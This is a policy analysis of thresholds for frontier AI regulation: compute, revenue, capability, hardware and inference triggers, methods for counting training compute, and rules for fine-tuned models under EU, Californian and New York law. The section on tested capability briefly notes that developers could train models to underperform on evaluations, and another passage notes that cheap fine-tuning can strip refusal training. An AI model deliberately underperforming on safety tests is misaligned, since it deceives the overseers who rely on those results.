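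*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic developer triggers, such as staff numbers. It gives two reasons: small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential models, and such triggers could cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the huge company but could still miss the small developer. Even if staff and experiments cost five times as much as the final training run, a developer could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model for $420 million, based on Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million for that much compute. This is well below a $1 billion trigger.

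The simplest way to apply a rule to developers is to list them by name. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement from September 2026, applies to the six companies that signed it (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). A list requires no calculation, but the accord does not cover other companies that catch up with the signatories.

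### California's revenue tier

California's SB 53 combines a model trigger with a developer trigger. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). A developer therefore can't get under the threshold by moving revenue to a sister company.

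Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

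The table applies this law and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger to four invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run so far | Revenue last year | AI research spending | California's law | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | $600 million | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Established laboratory | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $10 billion | $8 billion | All duties | Covered |
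| Laboratory with efficient methods | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Retailer with a small AI team | 10²³ FLOP | $50 billion | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The revenue tier exempts the start-up from the heavier duties, even though its model may be as capable as the established laboratory's. California applies the revenue test only to developers above the compute threshold, because on its own the test would also cover the retailer. The efficient laboratory stays below that threshold, so it has no duties however much it earns.

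Even the largest developers have most of these duties only for models above the threshold. GPT-5 probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and if so, a company that had already trained GPT-4.5 would not have to publish a transparency report for a model like GPT-5. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe another hybrid that would close this gap, in which training a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP would bring the developer's other risky activities under the law.

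### Tested capability

A capability trigger most directly targets what worries legislators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares it to the US limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories check by testing the product itself. If the tests were accurate, the trigger would cover small but dangerous models and exclude large harmless ones.

The United States adopted a trigger of this type in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order requires several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure.

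Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was complete, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown.

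Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to underperform on them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early access could also help the government with cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. But a developer can't predict whether a planned model will cross a secret threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

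De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, reports that while officials were drafting the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 under restrictions for two weeks. The government had published no criteria for the process. De Mooy suggests following export control, where governments published limits such as encryption key length but kept their assessment methods classified. Combining a public compute or capability screen with secret detailed tests seems the best way to keep the tests accurate while letting developers know whether to expect a review.

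Publishing a screen would not make the tests available earlier, so a capability trigger still can't require safeguards from the first day of training. Low scores are also weak evidence of safety, because slight changes in a prompt can alter the results and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Executive Order 14409 reduces this problem by giving the assessment to the government, but only for developers that volunteer. The assessment also covers only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

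A fixed score threshold becomes outdated as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI as systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. Under this definition, a developer has to compare its system with competitors' systems to know whether the system qualifies.

Sources also disagree about whether outsiders can check capability more easily than compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that outsiders may be able to repeat a capability test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. Heim and Koessler consider capability much harder to verify, because the checker needs expertise and more information about the model. Both can be right, because the answer can change once a model is released. Before release, a cloud provider can confirm chip use without seeing the model,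 and after release, any competent laboratory with access can rerun a public test.

### Hardware

A hardware rule can apply before anyone has planned a particular model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only developers who accept oversight should get the latest AI chips. Because these chips are scarce, developers would have a strong reason to agree, and secret training runs would be harder to equip.

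Hardware shows how much work a cluster could do, but not whether that work is training new models or running finished ones. A rule attached to hardware also burdens cloud providers and other operators, who may know little about their customers' models.

The usual error with a compute limit is that it covers harmless work, and lowering the limit makes this worse. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns that use small models with that needed for common business and academic tasks. The compute for one academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit low enough to block the harmful campaigns would also disrupt much legitimate work.

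### Inference

Rules could also apply when somebody runs a model. They could then cover abilities that come from longer reasoning or added software tools, which training compute doesn't measure. Ansari finds that none of the threshold regimes he compares attaches a duty to inference. California's law, which he doesn't include, comes closer by requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but its threshold still counts only training compute.

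An inference rule might require the firm that serves a model to check who its customers are and keep records, as some researchers have proposed for firms that rent out training clusters. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying claims and enforcing limits, and found that major providers already use technology that could support 15 of them. That does not mean the technology would satisfy a regulator, and Ansari assumed a cooperative provider and users of limited skill. He found no mechanism adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

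Customers who train models are few and easy to identify, while inference involves vast numbers of small, often automated requests. Monitoring those requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording chip use during a training run. It also misses people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

### When to combine triggers

| Trigger | Earliest moment of use | Typical error | Best use |
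|---|---|---|---|
| Model, by training compute | When the developer plans the training run | Misses capable models trained efficiently | Early notice and a first round of tests |
| Developer, by AI spending or revenue | When the company sets its budget or knows last year's revenue | Misses dangerous models from small firms | Company-wide duties, such as security and staff vetting |
| Tested capability | When a partly trained model is good enough to test | Misses abilities that the tests don't cover or bring out | Choosing safeguards before release |
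| Hardware | When a supplier sells the chips | Covers harmless work on similar machines | Early warning and conditions on access to chips |
| Inference | When someone first runs the model | Misses copies on users' own machines | Controlling access to hosted models |

Legislators should combine triggers when one makes up for the other's typical error. Requiring both triggers narrows a law, as California's revenue tier does for the heavier duties. But such a law can't apply until both facts are known. California's revenue tier causes no delay, because the previous year's revenue is known before training starts. A law that required both high compute and a high test score couldn't apply until the model had been tested.

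Joining triggers with "or" broadens a law and lets it apply as soon as either trigger is known to be met. This suits duties that are easy to meet, such as notification, where missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one.

A rule can also use triggers in sequence, so that compute or spending determines which developers it covers and capability tests determine which safeguards they need. California does this in part, but AGORA's text of the law leaves large developers to set their own capability thresholds. A regulator could set them instead, once there are tests it trusts.

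For the first step, a legislator could cover any company with either training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP or AI spending above $1 billion. Of the four hypothetical companies, this would cover the start-up, which the spending trigger alone misses, and the efficient laboratory, which California's law misses. It would still leave out the retailer.

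## Counting the compute of a training run

Applying a compute threshold requires an estimate of the compute used in each training run. Developers normally estimate this either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow both methods. The two should give roughly the same total for the same run, so most disputes are about which operations to count.

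### From the model's design

When a language model reads a token during training, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. This forward pass therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, takes about 4 more. That gives 6 operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeated data each time. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

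Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, reports that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's 10²⁶.

### From the hardware

The second method is the arithmetic of the earlier A100 example, written as a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

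N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

Developers often publish N × L as a single number of chip-hours. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with training figures for the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

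30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training runs fall well short of their hardware's full speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, put utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. The table shows how much the compute estimate depends on utilisation.

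| Assumed utilisation | Training compute | Compared with the design method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 42% lower |
| 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13% lower |
| 35% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1% higher |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 16% higher |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 45% higher |
| 60% | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 74% higher |

The two methods agree at about 35%. Meta reported roughly 40% for the main stage of pre-training. The published hours may include time when the chips were restarting after a failure or doing other work, which would explain the gap.

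The choice makes no legal difference for this model, because every figure in the table is above the EU threshold and below California's. Utilisation matters a great deal for a model close to a threshold, though, and a careless assumption can cause a large error. The European Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which would make the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B almost 1.5 times the design method's.

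### Where the estimates go wrong

The formula 6 × P × D assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse. The most common kind, a mixture of experts, contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, P should include only the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 600 billion parameters would wrongly give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

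A smaller error comes from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The formula omits the part of this work that grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result for Llama 3.1 405B with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the formula's result is about 6% lower. Meta trained this model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

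The European Commission's test for when developers can ignore this error is of little use. A model passes if it has significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input, so a model with only a billion parameters would pass with an input of a billion tokens. The drafters probably meant the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.

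Number formats cause problems mainly in the hardware method. A format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so using that figure for Llama 3.1 would double the estimate. When a training run mixes formats, the developer has to use the right peak speed for each period of work.

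The rules don't distinguish between number formats. The European Commission counts every operation equally, as does *Measuring Training Compute*, a set of recommendations from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. California's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations", as National Law Review notes, so a developer can't avoid it by training with whole numbers. Equal treatment seems reasonable for the usual formats, because Erben and colleagues report that at the same total FLOP, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers.

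It is harder to defend for experimental models that use a single bit per parameter and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. But they base that number on the energy each operation consumes. An addition is still an operation, so the reduction would be much smaller under a rule that counts all operations equally.

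Recomputation affects both methods. During the forward pass, a chip normally stores intermediate results for the backward pass. If memory is short, the developer can have the chip discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token, which raises the number actually performed from 6 to 8. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude these extra operations because they save memory without improving the model.

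The design formula leaves out repeated operations automatically. In the hardware method, the result depends on how the developer defines utilisation. If chips run at 40% of their peak but a quarter of their operations are repeats, the figure to enter is 30%, to exclude the repeats. Some monitoring software instead reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be near 100% even when the chip is running at well under half its peak speed.

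### Which method to prefer

The Frontier Model Forum considers the design method more precise and often preferable, and suggests developers might use the hardware method for a first estimate. Erben and colleagues mostly recommend the hardware method to regulators. It works for any training technique, and developers are less protective of chip-hours than of a model's architecture or dataset size.

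Their preference is conditional, because hardware records show that a chip was working but not always what the work was for, particularly if two jobs shared it. A rule that counts reinforcement learning but excludes evaluation requires the developer to separate the two, which is easier to do from the design of each job than from hardware records. Each exclusion that a legislator adds therefore makes hardware records less useful. The records are also bulky, and on a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues advise regulators to accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for each chip.

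They would also require developers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). For Llama 3.1 405B, with 40% utilisation in the hardware method, that gives about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A wide gap between the estimates would be a reason to look for a mistake. The European Commission didn't adopt this proposal and lets developers choose one method.

### What belongs in the total

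Developing a model usually takes many more operations than the final training run. The developer also tests ideas on small models, abandons some runs, generates training data with older models and repeatedly evaluates the result.

The European Commission's general rule, which applies to the 10²⁵ threshold, is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. The same model can therefore have two different compute totals under EU law.

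California's statute covers this much more briefly. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a developer counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the rule in nearly the same way. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, failed runs or evaluation, so a developer has to decide whether they are part of the "original training run".

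When it is unclear whether an activity's compute should count, Erben and colleagues propose counting it if the computation directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of that particular model. This is broader than the earlier approach of Heim and Koessler, who count only pre-training. Heim co-wrote both studies.

| Activity | European Commission | California's statute | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues |
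|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts generated during reinforcement learning | Counts, under the general rule | Probably counts | Not addressed | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Excluded if other models could reuse it |
| Abandoned runs and versions | Excluded if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded |
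| Small-scale experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded if discarded | Excluded |
| Evaluation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Excluded |
| Training a separate reward model | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Usually excluded |

**Reinforcement learning.** The model generates attempts, often called rollouts, and the developer trains it on some or all of them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains once on every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If the developer discards 80% of the attempts before training, generation accounts for more than 60%.

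In some systems, generating the training data takes nearly all the compute. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of that compute. Erben and colleagues use this case to argue for including self-play, since the games were tailored to the model's state at the time and would have been much less useful to another model. The Commission's annex doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they contribute to the model's capabilities and are private data generated by a model, so it would be hard to argue that they fall outside the EU total.

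The European Commission and its outside advisers disagree about how to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The advisers, Erben and colleagues, would leave out the compute used to generate data that could train any model, just as nobody counts the effort behind text written by people. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

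Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, although it calls this model a relatively extreme case. The data came from GPT-4o, a separate and stronger model. A developer that generates data with another company's model may have to estimate the compute involved if that company keeps the model's size secret.

The Commission's rule also has a gap. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public data. That makes sense for text collected from the internet. But as written, the exclusion also seems to cover data that a developer generates for its own model and then publishes, even though the developer knows how much compute it used to generate that data.

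**Abandoned runs and experiments.** The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training methods. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. The Forum's members benefit from lower totals, but the reasoning is sound. A large laboratory's experiments inform many later models, and there is no obvious way to divide the experiments' compute among those models.

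It is harder to decide what to count when a developer fine-tunes ten versions of a model, tests them all and releases the best. The Commission's reasoning on synthetic data implies that the compute for the other nine counts, since the developer needed them to find the best one, while the Forum's reasoning implies that it doesn't. The annex doesn't settle the question. A regulator should, because choosing the best of many versions can improve the released model in the same way as choosing the best of many samples.

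**Evaluation.** The European Commission does not count purely diagnostic work, including evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Counting these tests would give a developer just below a threshold a reason to run fewer of them.

Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety training from the compute count, though the same argument might seem to favour it. Excluding it would answer Hooker's complaint that extra safety work can push a model over a threshold. But safety training is often difficult to separate from training that adds capability, and one technique can do both. If safety training were excluded, a developer could label a good deal of ordinary post-training as safety work.

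**Reward models.** In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often scores the trained model's attempts. The European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the reward model, or the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model in distillation. Epoch AI regards reward models as a serious omission from current rules, because the quality of their feedback determines what the trained model learns, and building one can involve generating millions of responses. Including them would require a rule for dividing the compute when one reward model helps train several models.

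Epoch AI's public estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data, so its figure for a model may be lower than the one the developer must compare with the EU threshold.

The European Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 18 July 2026 as the publication date of guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules. The original guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, so the 2026 date is probably a misprint and not the date of a revision.

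### One project under two rules

Suppose a developer builds a dense model with 500 billion parameters. An older model of the same size writes 15 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The developer keeps 3 trillion for pre-training and publishes none of the 15 trillion. The table compares the Commission's counting rule with a narrow reading of California's statute, which excludes producing the data from the training run. All figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Californian threshold is 10.

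| Activity | Operations | California, read narrowly | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 26 trillion tokens | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Fine-tuning on 200 billion tokens | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens of attempts in reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training on 2 trillion of those tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Generating 15 trillion tokens of synthetic data | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
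| Evaluating the model on 500 billion tokens | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| An abandoned pre-training run | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Small experiments | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13.71** | **8.96** | **10.46** |

The model is 10% below 10²⁶ FLOP under the narrow reading and about 5% above it under the Commission's rule. The difference comes entirely from synthetic data, and the total exceeds 10²⁶ only if the discarded data is included. Counting only the 3 trillion tokens that the developer kept would give a total of 9.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

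The EU threshold is ten times lower, so this model exceeds it under either rule. In California, the choice of rule determines whether the company becomes a frontier developer. Its lawyers would probably choose the narrow reading, which the statute's short definition doesn't clearly rule out. A legislator who wants synthetic data to count should include it explicitly in the definition.

The first column also shows that a developer and its cloud provider can reach different totals without either making a mistake. A provider that rented out all the chips would see at least 13.71 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work, over 50% more than the developer's figure under the narrow reading.

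### Small activities and error margins

Developers don't need to track every operation. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The simple formula would narrowly fail that standard for Llama 3.1 405B because it omits attention operations. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked for it. Their example is a stage of Tülu 405B's post-training in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. That stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

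An allowance of 20% does not matter for a model far from any threshold. But in the invented project, leaving out synthetic data would change the result, even though it is only 14% of the Commission's total.

The Frontier Model Forum also proposes that if several versions of one pre-trained model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best-performing version in a fixed period, such as six months. This would save a lot of repetitive work, but a weaker version could be more dangerous, for instance if it has had less safety training.

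The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, not the true one, it leaves more room for overestimates than for underestimates. If Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, any report between about 2.9 and 5.4 × 10²⁵ would be within the margin. In the hardware method, that range corresponds to assuming a utilisation of 27% to 49%.

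The two standard methods can differ by more than this margin. Erben and colleagues compared pairs of estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the higher estimate is correct, a developer that reported the lower one would be outside the margin. The geometric mean of the two would be within about 18% of each. But developers have better records than outsiders, so their own estimates should usually be closer together.

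Near a threshold, the margin of error can determine which side a model falls on. A model that took 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train could have an acceptable estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The developer can't simply pick the low end of the range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement. But a regulator would struggle to show that a company had assumed 35% utilisation instead of 40% just to lower the estimate. To be sure of staying under 10²⁵ despite a 30% error, a developer would need an estimate below about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

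California's statute specifies no margin, so a company with an estimate of 9 × 10²⁵ bears the risk that the true figure is above 10²⁶.

The European Commission justifies its 30% margin partly on the grounds that compute is hard to estimate before training is complete. This is much less of a problem afterwards, when the developer knows how many tokens the model processed and how long the chips ran. A regulator could reasonably keep the 30% margin for the first notification and require a more accurate figure once the model is finished.

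## Assigning compute to fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

Many companies that sell an AI product start from a model someone else trained. They fine-tune it, train a smaller model on its answers, or merge it with another model. A regulator has to decide whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the new model's total and, if it does, which company has the legal duties.

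How much compute counts toward a model and who is responsible for that model are separate questions. A law can count all the compute behind a fine-tuned model and still place no duty on the firm that fine-tuned it. In both the EU and New York, the rules on these two questions can leave a model above a threshold with nobody responsible for it.

### Three ways to count inherited compute

A law could count only the compute that a modifier adds, or count everything back to the original training run. It could also cover modifiers only when they add more than a set share of the original model's compute. The table applies each method to three invented firms. The first two methods use the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the third uses a share of one third.

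| Modifier | New compute only | All compute | More than a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up adds 10²¹ FLOP to a base model of 3 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ to the same base model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ to a base model of 3 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Counting only new compute spares small firms, but it treats a capable model as a small one when most of its training happened earlier. If the same method applied to a large developer's own updates, the total for each new version would exclude all the compute used to train the previous one.

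Counting all the compute used to make a modified model, including the base model's training, describes the model better but puts a heavy burden on small developers who modify models. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, 10²¹ FLOP costs about $700. A start-up that spent this much on fine-tuning would have the same duties as the company that spent about $21 million on the base model, and so would everyone else who fine-tuned it.

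A share rule avoids this but becomes lenient with the largest base models. The laboratory in the last row adds more compute than the EU threshold for a whole model, but only 5% of the compute used to train the base model. A legislator could instead cover anyone who exceeds either the share or a fixed amount, such as 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU uses a share, but only for firms other than the original provider, the company legally responsible for the model. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after starting its main pre-training run as work on the same model, even after release. This includes work a contractor does on the provider's behalf. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, the provider's updates therefore never create a new model, however much compute they take.

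A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

When a firm retrains all the parameters of a dense model, the number of parameters is the same on both sides of this comparison, so the test is roughly whether the firm trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute to treat modifiers of small and large models equally.

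Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute, and the Commission calls the rule mainly forward-looking. But the share of compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model, since a little post-training can greatly improve a model. A modification that uses little compute might also undo the training that made a model refuse dangerous requests, which would change its risk without making it more capable.

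The guidelines leave room for such cases because the one-third figure is only an indication. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that the Commission will decide case by case what counts as significant. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A firm that makes a model much more dangerous with little compute can't tell from these two documents whether it has become a provider. Neither is binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

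It can also be unclear who made the modification. Many firms fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never receive its weights (the model's parameters). The Commission would decide these cases individually too, and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuning is part of its own model's development and the one-third test doesn't apply.

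A modifier that becomes a provider takes on new duties, while the original provider remains responsible for its own model. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. It must document its changes, publish a summary of the new training data and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original is in the strictest class, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The FAQ mentions only the lighter duties, so a firm relying on it could badly underestimate its duties when modifying a model in the strictest class.

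The rule appears unchanged since its publication. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm publication, reports no revision of it and lists no change for modifiers in the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The rule now matters more because the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026.

### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

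If the original provider hasn't disclosed its training compute and the modifier can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount for a third of that compute. The fixed amount is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the strictest class, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise.

| Original model's compute | Class | A third of the true figure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁴ | Ordinary | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
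| 3 × 10²⁵ | Strictest | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Strictest | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

For these models, the fallback is 3 to 90 times lower than a third of the true training compute. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore turn its customers into providers.

The fallback can also be too high, because the Commission can place a model in the strictest class even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. If it did this to the protein model ESM3, which took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the fallback would be about ten times as high as a third of ESM3's actual training compute.

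These fixed amounts come from an earlier version of the rule. According to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*, the Commission's spring 2025 working document proposed fixed limits for all modifiers, at a third of 10²² and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines set the limits as a share of the original model's compute. They kept fixed limits only where that compute is unknown, and raised the lower one tenfold.

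The Commission could make the fallback mostly unnecessary by requiring providers to disclose the compute they used to firms that build on their models. According to the Commission's FAQ, the documentation that providers prepare for authorities includes this figure. The documentation for firms that build on the model includes its parameters and the type of training data, but not its compute. A regulator can therefore ask for the figure, but a modifier who needs it for the one-third test may have to guess.

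### Two modifications in a row

Suppose a base model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so one third of its compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. Firm A adds 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the result, and firm B adds another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to firm A's version.

| Comparison | Share | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's work against the base model | 20% | No |
| Firm B's work against the base model | 20% | No |
| Firm B's work against firm A's version | 17% | No |
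| Both firms' work against the base model | 40% | Yes |

The guidelines compare the compute used for "the modification" with that used for "the original model". They don't define the original model for a firm that modifies an already modified model, but firm B stays below a third whether the original is the base model or firm A's version. The section on modifiers has no rule for adding up the compute of successive firms, so neither firm becomes a provider under the one-third test. Five such firms could together double the compute behind the base model without any of them becoming a provider under that test.

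The Commission could still argue that one of the modifications caused a significant change by itself. It would find this harder to argue for a change that resulted from the two together, because the test concerns what a single modifier did. This limit conflicts with the Commission's reason for making large modifiers responsible, which is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will affect systemic risk. A 40% addition is no easier to foresee when two strangers make it than when one does.

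If neither firm knew or could estimate the base model's compute, both would become providers, because 6 × 10²⁴ is well above the fallback of 3.3 × 10²⁴. Their status would then depend on what the base model's developer had published.

An aggregation rule would solve the problem by comparing the threshold with all the compute added since the last version that had a responsible provider. Firm B would then become a provider, because the combined total is 40%. This is somewhat harsh on firm B, which added only half of that compute, but only firm B can test the final version before release. It would need to know how much compute firm A had used, so the rule should require every modifier to pass that figure on.

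### New York's rule on who used the compute

New York's RAISE Act has no share rule. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the Act, adds compute from later training to that of the original run, as California's statute does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that post-training could therefore take a model over 10²⁶ FLOP even if its original training run did not.

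However, the bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. On the most natural reading, a firm that spends $700 fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model has no duties.

The same reading leaves a gap just above the threshold. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But neither company has used 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model has no frontier developer. The alternative reading counts the base model's training compute as "used" by the modifier, but this would also cover the $700 firm. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

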